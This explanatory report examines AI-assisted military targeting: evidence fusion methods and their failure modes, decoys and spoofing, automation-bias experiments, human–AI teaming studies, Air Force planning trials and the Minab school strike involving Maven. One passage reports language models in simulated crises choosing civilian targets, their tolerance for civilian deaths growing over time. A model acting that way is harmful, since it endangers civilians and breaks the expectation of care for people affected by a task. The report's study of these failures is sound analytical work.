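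The method is designed to ignore copies, so this result mainly confirms that it works as intended. A more useful finding is that in 4 of 12 tests with duplicated sources, counting the copies separately improved two standard measures of accuracy but made the system's confidence a worse guide to which answers were right. A buyer who tested only accuracy might therefore prefer a system that wrongly counts copies as separate sources. The method also needs correct records of where the data came from, and staff can easily lose these when they retype target lists into spreadsheets and slides.

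### How a record ages

A record that was accurate when written can also be wrong by the time someone uses it. In an invented example, analysts enter a site in a database as military when they are 95 percent sure of it, and 3 percent of such sites change to civilian use each year. After ten years, the chance that the site is still military is 0.95 × 0.97¹⁰, or about 70 percent.

Then a satellite picture shows something like a playground, which is 20 times more likely at a civilian site than at a military one. The odds that the site is military were 70 to 30, or about 2.3 to 1. Dividing them by 20 gives 0.12 to 1, or about a 10 percent chance that the site is military. If the staff ignore the record's age, they start from 95 to 5, or 19 to 1, and the same picture lowers those odds only to 0.95 to 1, a 49 percent chance.

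At 10 percent, few people would regard the site as a military target. At 49 percent, a reviewer who trusts the database might.

A rough figure for how many sites change use each year would correct most of the error, even if nobody knows the exact one. At 1 percent a year, the final answer is 23 percent, and at 5 percent a year it is 6 percent. Both are far below the 49 percent that results from assuming no site ever changes, so that assumption is a more serious mistake than using an imprecise rate.

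The calculation should use the date somebody last observed the site, because a file copied last week may carry last week's date even if nobody has looked at the site for ten years. The right rate of ageing also depends on the type of fact. A building's use may stay the same for decades, while a launcher's reported position can be useless after ten minutes.

### Near-total conflict and Zadeh's example

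In ordinary probability, a program has to divide a total of 1 among definite answers, even when the evidence can't separate them. Dempster–Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster began in 1967 and Glenn Shafer developed in 1976, lets the program assign part of that total to a group of answers instead. Image software might assign a mass of 0.6 to "launcher" and 0.4 to "launcher or crane truck". The *belief* in a launcher is the mass that supports it specifically, here 0.6. Its *plausibility* is all the mass that doesn't rule it out, here 1. The gap between them, here 0.4, measures how much the evidence leaves open.

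Dempster's rule combines two sources by multiplying each mass from one by each mass from the other and assigning the product to the answers those two masses have in common. Suppose a radio intercept assigns 0.5 to "launcher" and 0.5 to "anything". The combined mass for "launcher" rises to 0.8, and "launcher or crane truck" keeps 0.2. Some pairs of masses have no answer in common, as when one source supports "launcher" and the other "bus". The rule discards the total of their products, called the conflict, *K*, and divides the remaining masses by 1 − *K* so that they add up to 1.

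Lotfi Zadeh, a mathematician and computer scientist, criticized this division in 1979 using an example of two doctors. One gives a patient a 0.99 chance of meningitis and a 0.01 chance of a brain tumour. The other gives 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a tumour. They overlap only on the tumour, where the product is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so *K* is 0.9999. Dividing that product by 1 − *K*, which is also 0.0001, gives 1. By Dempster's rule, the patient certainly has the disease that both doctors considered almost impossible. The result would be the same if each had given the tumour one chance in a million. Zadeh and Ralescu call the division "open to question" in *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2013), a paper that dates from 1986.

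Defenders of the rule blame the way Zadeh set up the problem. *Zadeh Example*, a worked example for the R package dst, credits this reply to Rolf Haenni in 2005. The first doctor assigns zero to concussion, which mathematically means that concussion is impossible. If each doctor is right about what is impossible, only the tumour remains, and it is correct to be certain of it.

A small change to the numbers supports Haenni. If each doctor moves 0.001 from their favourite diagnosis to the other doctor's, the same rule gives meningitis and concussion about 48 percent each and the tumour about 5 percent. The absurd result came from the zeros each doctor had given the other's diagnosis. The worked example instead treats the doctors as having chosen from different lists of diseases, which puts 0.98 on "meningitis or concussion".

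*DSmT*, a paper that promotes a rival theory, objects that Haenni solved a modified problem, not the original one. That is true, but in practice an engineer may be right to make that modification. A zero from image software seldom means that something is impossible; more often, the training data didn't include that kind of object.

*A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, by Dezert, Tchamova and Han, describes a case that should worry users of sensor fusion because the result looks normal. Image software assigns a mass of 0.6 to "launcher" and 0.4 to "launcher or crane truck". A radar program assigns 0.8 to "bus", 0.1 to "launcher or crane truck" and 0.1 to "launcher, crane truck or bus". Dempster's rule returns the image software's masses unchanged, so the radar's strong evidence for a bus has no effect. This happens because the image software assigned no mass to "bus".

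Dezert and colleagues also designed an electrical circuit with lamps whose currents matched the doctors' opinions. When both halves of the circuit were on, the currents added up, and the result resembled an average of the two opinions. They took this as proof that Dempster's rule contradicts nature. The argument is weak because two lamps can shine at once, but a vehicle can't be both a launcher and a bus.

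Other researchers changed what happens to the conflict. Applied to the two doctors, the best-known rules give these results:

| Rule | What happens to the conflict | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster | The rule discards it and scales up the rest | Tumour 1 |
| Smets | It stays on "none of these answers" | None of these 0.9999, tumour 0.0001 |
| Yager | It moves to "any of the three" | Any of the three 0.9999, tumour 0.0001 |
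| Dubois and Prade | Each part goes to the pair of answers that clashed | Meningitis or concussion 0.9801, each of the other pairs 0.0099, tumour 0.0001 |
| Proportional redistribution | The two clashing answers share each part in proportion to their masses | Meningitis and concussion 0.49985 each, tumour 0.0003 |

*A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule* and *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* compare such rules on a milder version, in which each doctor gives the tumour 10 percent, and find the same pattern. With Yager's rule, a commander would learn almost nothing about the target but would know that the sources had not settled the question. Proportional redistribution produces two equal favourites, a result that could also come from two sources that were both unsure. The rules of Smets, Yager, and Dubois and Prade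 seem safer for a decision that a person will review, because they leave the conflict visible.

A simpler idea is to keep Dempster's rule and reject its result whenever the conflict, *K*, is too high. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* objects that designers have to choose the limit more or less arbitrarily. A low *K* also doesn't prove that the rule has used both sources, because the radar that vanished would have no influence at any level of *K*.

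### Recent methods that measure conflict

*Structure-Aware Prototype Guided Trusted Multi-View Classification* (2025) describes a family of machine-learning methods that use Dempster–Shafer fusion, and warns that conflicting evidence can make their results unreliable unless designers train the methods carefully.

*Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes how the software combines its sources according to the amount of conflict, measured as both disagreement between sources and vagueness within each one. The method follows a weighted consensus when conflict is low, but leans towards Dubois and Prade's rule and keeps the uncertainty when conflict is high. It bases the weights on past cases. If the combined answer was wrong in a similar situation, a source that pulled towards the error loses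 weight, and one that pulled the other way gains some.

On 16 public datasets, this method had a better average rank than eight other Dempster–Shafer methods and three common machine-learning methods. The historical weights contributed more than any other component. That makes sense, because a source's track record can't be inferred from the current disagreement alone. Armed forces would struggle to build this record, though, because it requires past cases in which someone established the truth, and they often can't inspect the sites they have bombed.

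The data also came from fields such as medicine and geography. *Correlation-Aware Evidential Fusion for Trusted Multi-View Classification* (2026), which deals with sources that are not independent, likewise uses standard datasets such as handwritten digits. The people who supplied those data were not trying to deceive the software.

### Decoys and spoofing

An enemy can deliberately create false evidence that misleads several sensors in the same way. In 2022, Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post that wooden copies of the American HIMARS rocket launcher had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Ukraine benefits from this claim, but the method is plausible. If the builders add a heater, the copy may fool a thermal camera as well as an ordinary one, so two types of sensor that would normally count as independent make the same mistake.

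Decoys also reduce the share of flags that are correct. In the base-rate example with 10,000 objects, 77 percent of flags were correct after two independent checks. If the enemy adds 100 decoys that pass both checks as often as real launchers do, the figure drops to 43 percent, even though the software works as well as before on all the other objects.

In June 2021, the naval analyst H. I. Sutton reported for USNI News that two NATO warships, one British and one Dutch, had apparently sailed from Odesa to within a few kilometres of the Russian naval base at Sevastopol. Their tracks came from AIS, the radio system ships use to broadcast their positions. Live webcams showed both ships still in port at Odesa. The contradiction exposed the tracks as spoofing, the sending of false signals that a receiver accepts as genuine. Software that averaged the reports or discarded the webcam footage as an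 outlier would have removed the only evidence of the deception.

Deliberate deception is a problem for any method that trusts the majority. If software lowers the weight of whichever source disagrees with the others, an enemy who fools two sensors out of three also makes the software discount the third. Weighting sensors by their past accuracy doesn't solve this, because a clever enemy will target the sensor with the best record. An enemy can also plant a few false reports so that staff doubt the good ones and wait until the target has gone.

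### What one fused symbol hides

A fused track usually reaches the screen as one symbol with a position, an identity and perhaps a quality grade, partly for historical reasons. Bath explains that on the military data links Link-11 and Link-16, the ships and aircraft in a network agree on which of them has the best track of an object, and only that one transmits it. A full description of the track, including its errors, would take 33 numbers, but the links send about six, with the uncertainty reduced to one coarse index. This saves scarce radio capacity, and a person couldn't read 33 numbers for every aircraft anyway.

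The same symbol can stand for very different evidence. The average is 50 percent whether two sources both put the probability of a launcher at 50 percent or one puts it at 99 percent and the other at 1 percent. If both sources are unsure, the staff may need only a sharper picture. If the sources conflict, somebody should find out whether a sensor has failed, a record is out of date or the enemy is deceiving one of the sources.

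According to *Track-to-Track Association and Ambiguity Management in the Presence of Sensor Bias*, matching algorithms typically produce a list of the best possible pairings, each with its likelihood. A display that shows only the most likely pairing also hides the rejected ones, so the operator can't tell whether it was far more likely than the next pairing or only slightly more likely.

Bath writes that duplicate tracks undermine operators' confidence, because operators often know from other sources that only one aircraft is there. A swap is far more dangerous but harder to notice, because the screen still shows two symbols for two aircraft. Loosening the matching rule to remove duplicates therefore makes the picture look more reliable while making swaps more likely.

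## How well do people check a machine's recommendation?

Operators can recognize a duplicate track if they have a source besides the screen and use it. In psychologists' experiments, many people ignored such a source even when it was in front of them the whole time.

### Wrong prompts and missing prompts

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People make an error of commission when they act on wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a crane truck that software has labeled a launcher. They make an error of omission when they miss something because the software didn't flag it, such as a launcher it didn't mark with a yellow box.

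In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that measured both. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched four gauges and a map, and pressed a button when a gauge reached its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced these events and which button to press. The experimenters warned them that the aid sometimes made mistakes but the gauges and map were always accurate.

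The flights contained 100 events. The aid handled 88 correctly, gave no prompt for six and gave a wrong instruction for the other six. Skitka reported to NASA in *Automation* that people with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events, compared with 0.18 for people without it. People with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although a gauge or the map contradicted every one. Only one person followed none of them, and 23 percent followed all six. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gave the results as percentages, with people following 65 percent of the wrong instructions and missing 41 percent of the unprompted events with the aid and 3 percent without it.

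Users of the aid guessed that it was right about 81 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent, yet they still followed it when the instruments showed that it was wrong. Exaggerated faith in the aid therefore doesn't explain their errors. Skitka told Aviation Today that people like to take short cuts, which fits the results better.

The aid was still useful overall. People who used it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for people without it. They got 11 more right on the ordinary events and 6 fewer on the twelve where the aid failed. If they had behaved the same way with a worse aid, the benefit would have disappeared once the aid failed on about one event in five. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which is reasonable for buttons and gauges but not when an error could mean firing a missile at a bus.

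Professional pilots did no better on a similar test. On simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire, yet nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. Afterwards, they wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also found in *Automation Bias* that pilots were likely to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared. An officer may therefore sincerely but wrongly report having checked a target against other evidence. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect in that study. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more often and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful people are more inclined to feel accountable.

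Adding a second person doesn't necessarily help. In a follow-up experiment Skitka's group published in 2000, two-person crews made errors of omission and commission as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not omission.

In 2004, Mary Cummings examined the question with a prototype aid for redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight. Operators showed signs of automation bias, and more automation did not necessarily improve their performance. In related tests of Tomahawk strike planning, people used the software more often under time pressure but did not significantly change how they solved the problem.

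Experience seems to help in some settings and hurt in others. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced rated about 80 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82 to 46 percent, a smaller but still large drop. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias* warns against generalizing from such results, because more experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission. Perhaps knowing the subject helps people recognize bad advice, but years of using a reliable machine teach them to stop checking for problems when it raises no alert.

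### Friend or foe in seven seconds

The largest military-themed experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024), surveyed 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones by the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and decided at random whether the advice was right. In a control condition, participants got no advice.

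People with the least AI background (a combined score for knowledge, familiarity and experience) changed 20 percent of their answers after AI advice. The rate rose to 25 percent for people with a moderate background and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to people knowing just enough about AI to feel confident in it.

The curve is plausible, but it doesn't measure mistakes, because changing an answer was often right. The participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing, so many of them had good reason to take advice. The top of the curve is also probably based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly. People switched three or four percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both less time and better-hidden aircraft,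 so the effect of time pressure alone is unknown.

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point took the same test. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the survey group. For only the trials where the AI was wrong, the estimates are about 8 and 18 percent after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

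This is the best evidence so far that future officers may resist bad advice better than civilians do. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI help, though they acknowledge they can't prove it. The groups differed in other ways too. The public took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, who volunteered for a little course credit. The cadets also got 77 percent right in practice, compared with 52 percent for the public. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, but the cadets may still have taken the test more seriously.

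Training doesn't always protect people from a machine's errors. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 20 hours of instruction on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically, and then had them diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half of the physicians received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. They averaged 73 percent, while the physicians who received unaltered advice averaged 85 percent.

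The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, which Kahn and colleagues regard as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the advice was right equally often under both descriptions. The cadets were trusting the description, which is sensible only if whoever writes it has tested the system honestly and under similar conditions.

### Rejecting good advice

People also make the opposite mistake, known as algorithm aversion, of rejecting advice that is better than their own judgment. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed this in 2015 by letting people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, with money at stake. People who had seen the model's forecasts chose it less often than those who had not, even if they had seen it outperform the human, because they had also seen it make mistakes.

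Kahn and colleagues classify about 45 percent of trials in both groups as algorithm aversion, which would make it far more common than automation bias. That figure probably includes people who agreed with the advice from the start. Each cadet had five easy rounds, and four ninths of the conditions gave correct or incorrect AI advice, or about 524 trials. They count 516, so they can hardly have excluded the trials in which cadet and AI already agreed. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how often officers reject good advice.

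A better-known example is the cruiser *Vincennes*. According to the Navy's investigation, the ship's Aegis system recorded an Iranian airliner climbing, while members of the crew reported it descending towards the ship. The correct altitude was available, but under stress the crew acted on a wrong one. Kahn and colleagues go further than the investigation supports when they write that Aegis correctly identified the airliner as civilian and that the crew rejected this.

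People trust a machine appropriately when they rely on it where it is reliable and check it where it isn't. To learn the difference, they need to find out when it was wrong, and they can't learn much from a short run of successes. A system that fails one time in ten has about a 4 percent chance of handling 30 cases without a failure. In targeting, even 30 confirmed cases may take a long time to collect. An officer who rejects a target may never learn what it was, and after a strike, pictures may show that a vehicle burned but not whether it was a launcher. If investigators find a mistake months later, the force may already be using different software.

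In a review published in 2016, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reported that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A more accurate program can still let fewer errors through overall. Suppose one program errs in 10 percent of cases and its users catch 60 percent of the errors, leaving uncaught errors in 4 percent of all cases. A better program errs in 2 percent of cases, and its users, who check less carefully, catch only 20 percent of the errors. Uncaught errors fall to 1.6 percent of all cases, although each error is now twice as likely to go uncaught.

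### When a person and a machine beat either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). These averages do not support the assumption, often made by armed forces, that a person and a machine together will outperform either one.

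The average hides a large difference. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same software accuracy and the same display for several tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
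| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Some researchers suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the software, while those who are bad at it do so in the wrong places.

A little algebra shows how hard the reviewer's job becomes as software improves. Let *m* be the share of recommendations that are right, *c* the share of wrong ones that the person corrects, and *o* the share of right ones that the person wrongly overrules. Then

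accuracy together = *m*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *m*)*c*

This exceeds the machine's own accuracy, *m*, only if (1 − *m*)*c* is larger than *m* × *o*. The limits below are for a person who corrects half of the machine's mistakes.

| Machine's accuracy | Share of good recommendations the person can overrule before the combination does worse |
|---|---|
| 60% | 33% |
| 73% | 18% |
| 90% | 5.6% |
| 97% | 1.5% |
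| 99% | 0.5% |

In the older test of Maven, analysts were far more accurate than the software, so a reviewer could improve its results considerably. If the software has since caught up, a reviewer can improve them much less.

Armed forces should not necessarily remove the person once the software is good enough, because average accuracy counts a missed launcher and a bombed bus as equal errors. If a commander considers a wrongful strike 20 times as bad as a missed target, the reviewer of a 97 percent accurate system can overrule up to 31 percent of correct recommendations before review does more harm than good. A person who can only veto strikes may therefore be well worth having even if they lower average accuracy. But a reviewer who vetoes nothing adds no benefit under this calculation, and over-reliance pushes *c* towards zero.

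Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second result rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. The team checked samples of 30 papers at each step, so some of the agents' errors may remain. This analysis shares almost no studies with the earlier one, so their agreement adds some support for the pattern.

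Dividing the work between people and AI may improve results more than having a person review all of it. In the 2026 analysis, experiments that gave people and AI different parts of a task had better results, even when compared with the better of the two working alone. This is only a correlation, and the 2024 analysis found just three experiments that assigned the parts in advance. Both analyses cover mostly ordinary tasks, so neither can show which parts of targeting to hand over.

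### Explanations that people can check

The two analyses by Vaccaro's team reached different results on whether explanations help people use AI advice. Explanations should help if reviewers accept bad advice because they can't see the reasons behind it. In the 2024 analysis, explanations made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, the gain over people working alone was larger when the AI explained itself. The team calls this finding exploratory because studies with explanations may differ from the others in other ways.

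Even if the later result holds, it doesn't show that explanations prevent over-reliance. When most of the advice is good, an explanation that makes people accept more advice, good or bad, will improve their average score. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues reported experiments in which people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easy to verify. Checking whether a highlighted path hits a wall is much quicker than solving a large maze. In easy mazes, explanations added little because people could check the answer without them.

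For a target reviewer, a sentence such as "the shape matches a rocket launcher" is a poor explanation because it repeats the conclusion while sounding like a reason. A time-stamped close-up of the launch rails is better, since the reviewer can look for the rails and notice that the picture is nine hours old. Some questions have no such quick check, such as whether the men beside a truck are fighters, which no highlighted image can prove. Drawing on a 2025 review, Kahn and colleagues likewise conclude that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently, and that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can make misplaced trust more likely.

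### The Air Force's DASH trials

The US Air Force has compared people and planning software in a series of trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Military operators and software developers met in Las Vegas in August 2025 for the second trial. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* (2025) announced the results that September. According to Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*, the software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams without it.

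The U.S. Department of War adds that two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, with accuracy "on par with human performance". A commander who spent ten seconds on each solution would need nearly 17 hours to read one program's output. In one case only 70 percent of the recommendations were valid, though a single change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent. At 70 percent, about 90 of the 300 solutions to a typical problem would be invalid, and a person or another program would have to filter them out.

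The third trial tested fuller plans that accounted for risk, fuel, timing, routes and the mix of forces. Nellis Air Force Base reports that software produced such plans in under a minute and that 97 percent of the best program's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans passed. Colonel John Ohlund said that his team had seen no hallucinations (invented facts). Breaking Defense (2026) contrasted this with the subtle errors that planning software made in other recent Air Force tests.

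These numbers are striking, but Ohlund directs the team that led the trials, so the Air Force was assessing its own work. The comparison is also between the best program and typical human performance. The human score of 48 percent is surprisingly low for experienced staff. Perhaps the problems were unusually hard, or the standard of validity depended heavily on things like fuel and timing, which software can calculate and people under pressure get wrong. The reported speeds are also slightly inconsistent. The Air Force describes the software as up to 90 percent faster, but cutting 19 minutes by 90 percent leaves almost two minutes, not the reported time of less than one.

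A more serious gap is that the figures compare plans made by software with plans made by people. They don't measure how well people chose among the software's plans or how often they noticed an invalid one, and a commander in the loop would have to do both. A plan judged valid might also fail against an enemy who jams radios and plants decoys. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts the enthusiastic official release on the second trial with the caution of an officer who spoke days later and wanted a human to decide whether a plan was the right thing to do.

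A plan can also satisfy every constraint on fuel and timing and still be unlawful. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, had three language models choose military actions in 90 simulated crises. All three chose civilian targets, with breach rates between 17 and 67 percent. Their tolerance for civilian deaths also rose during a crisis, from an average score of 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. No military staff had adapted the models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1) or checked their choices, and newer models have since replaced them. The rise still matters for review, because an officer who found the first few recommendations acceptable would have been reassured too early.

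### From the laboratory to a strike

People may check a machine's recommendation more carefully when a mistake could kill someone than students do in an experiment. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine are a reason to doubt this, since they were professionals doing a familiar job and had been reminded what to look for. But they knew they were in a simulator, so they knew no lives were at risk.

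Most of the other differences suggest that reviewers would do worse in war than in the experiments. Skitka's students had instruments that were always right, while an officer who checks a target against a database may be reading the same outdated record that misled the software. Half of the advice in the aircraft test was wrong. A useful targeting system should be wrong far less often, and people miss rare errors more easily. The cadets also identified each aircraft themselves before they saw any advice, whereas Maven's reviewers see the software's yellow box from the start. The low error rate at West Point may therefore be partly due to the order of the steps, which armed forces could copy, and not only to the quality of the cadets.

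The cadets also worked alone and had no superior waiting for an answer. A real approver may be tired, may have 40 more targets in the queue, and may have to explain a refusal to a commander who wants the strike. Fear of blame for civilian deaths encourages caution, and without experiments on working staffs it is hard to say which pressure is usually stronger.

The largest gap in the military evidence concerns errors of omission. The aircraft test could not measure them, because participants who received no advice had no chance to change their answers and because every aircraft appeared in the middle of the screen. Someone reviewing surveillance video would first have to notice that something was there.

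## What has happened where AI prepares targets in war?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, two missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. US target records wrongly listed the building as part of a military base. Staff had used the Maven Smart System to help choose that day's targets, and several groups of people had reviewed this one without catching the error.

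### The school in Minab

The number of people killed in the Minab school strike is uncertain. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, cites a Bloomberg count of more than 150, including at least 123 children. An earlier Bloomberg report, carried by the Los Angeles Times as *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), estimated nearly 200 dead, including 120 children. Iranian state broadcaster PressTV gave a toll of 168 in *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), while Iranian authorities told the New York Times at least 175. Human Rights Watch (2026) examined lists of the dead and matched some of the names with details on body bags and caskets.

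The evidence for what led to the strike is stronger at some points than at others:

| Link in the chain | Status |
|---|---|
| A US missile hit the school | Well supported, though President Trump has disputed it |
| The building had been separate from the base for years | Established by satellite pictures |
| The US target database still listed it as military | Unnamed officials told several news organisations |
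| An analyst noted the change in 2019, in a tool with no link to that database | Unnamed officials |
| Commanders received warnings that target records were out of date | Unnamed officials |
| Staff skipped the optional vetting of the target | Unknown |
| US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours | Established |
| That pace left less time for checks | Unnamed officials |
| Some staff expected Maven to catch outdated records | Unnamed officials |
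| Maven contributed to the error | Disputed by Palantir |

Cohen reports for CNN, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that the Pentagon's first two damage reviews indicated within a week that the United States had hit the school. Trump said in March that he believed Iran had hit it, and later that nobody would ever be able to say what happened.

Pictures from 2013 show the school building and a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard in the same compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. A picture from 2018 shows painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

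In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. Nobody who built target lists saw the note, because the tool wasn't connected to the official database, MIDB. Analysts looked at the building several more times in later years without updating the record. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes MIDB as a 1980s system that still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late.

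The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the target was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the playground was already visible. The age of the imagery therefore can't fully explain the error, because someone checking it for signs of civilian use could have found some.

Early accounts differed on what the planners thought they were hitting. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which carried a Washington Post report, one person familiar with the strike said the target list described the building as a factory. Another mentioned a nearby arms depot but did not know whether the planners had confused the two. Later reports consistently describe a Revolutionary Guard site.

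### Warnings, reviews and pace

A wrong record can stay in a database for years without harming anyone. A former senior defense official quoted in RSN's *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* said that once analysts have listed a target, it may go unreviewed until commanders consider a strike. The last review before a war is therefore especially important.

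Three sources told CNN that senior officers had received messages before the strike saying that the intelligence behind the target list was out of date. According to Common Dreams' summary of the report, commanders went ahead for reasons of "expediency". Analysts updated some of the records before the war began but could not finish. If the sources are right, commanders knew that some records were wrong but not which ones. Such a general warning is hard to act on, because a commander can only check the whole list, delay, or accept the risk.

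US doctrine makes target vetting optional. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, though it is unclear whether anyone started formal vetting. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism.

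The New Indian Express, drawing on Bloomberg, reports that intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, legal advisers and commanders all reviewed the proposed target, and that confidence in its military status stayed high throughout. A lawyer can correctly conclude that a naval facility is a lawful target without discovering that the building is a school. The reviews could have caught the mistake only if at least one group had checked fresh evidence about the building.

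Staff had little time to check the targets. Diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the attack, and they had to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets in a matter of days. If one person needs half an hour to compare a target with a recent satellite picture and a public map, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or about 21 people working three eight-hour days. The half hour is a guess, but the total suggests that the US military could have done a basic check even on that schedule.

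Torpey relays that the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm had shrunk by about 90 percent in recent years, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site before the launch.

### What Maven did and didn't do

The record went into Maven with those of other candidate targets, and Maven recommended the site as a target for the first day. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on the system and expected it to flag outdated or contradictory intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. If the account is accurate, they treated the absence of a warning as evidence that the records were sound, which is how errors of omission occur.

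According to Torpey, Palantir denied responsibility for the data or for finding errors in them, and said that nothing showed its software had failed. Two people who know its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data. This reasonably answers who should have corrected the record, but not whether the display or the training led users to believe that Maven checked it.

After the strike, according to a person familiar with the work, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The functions have reportedly caught some anomalies, but without a count of their false alarms and misses, this is weak evidence that they work. The change suggests that Palantir could have built such a check earlier if its customer had asked for one.

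Reports also conflict on the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, in Maven. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* says that Claude helps identify points of interest for intelligence staff but does not explicitly create targets. None of these accounts establishes that an AI system chose the school by itself.

The Pentagon's own investigation might settle some of this. An officer from outside Central Command led it and submitted a first version in April, which Central Command has held since. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* relayed that officials intended to wait until after the elections, although the report had been nearly complete for months. By early December, after the elections, the Pentagon had apparently still not released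 it. A House bill would require the Pentagon to send the report to a committee within 30 days of completion, but the 30 days would not start while the Pentagon describes the investigation as ongoing.

### Bad data, pace or software

Some writers regard Minab as an old kind of mistake. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites former officials who blame the people who built the target lists. The blogger dolos, in *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, guesses that the building entered a war plan when it was still military and was never removed. Lawfare blames the Pentagon's process for selecting targets, whether or not that process includes AI.

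History supports them up to a point. The Belgrade embassy bombing, another error in a target file, happened long before Project Maven. In 2015, also before Maven existed, US forces bombed a hospital in Afghanistan and killed 42 staff and patients (Hathaway and Khan, 2024, *“Mistakes” in War*).

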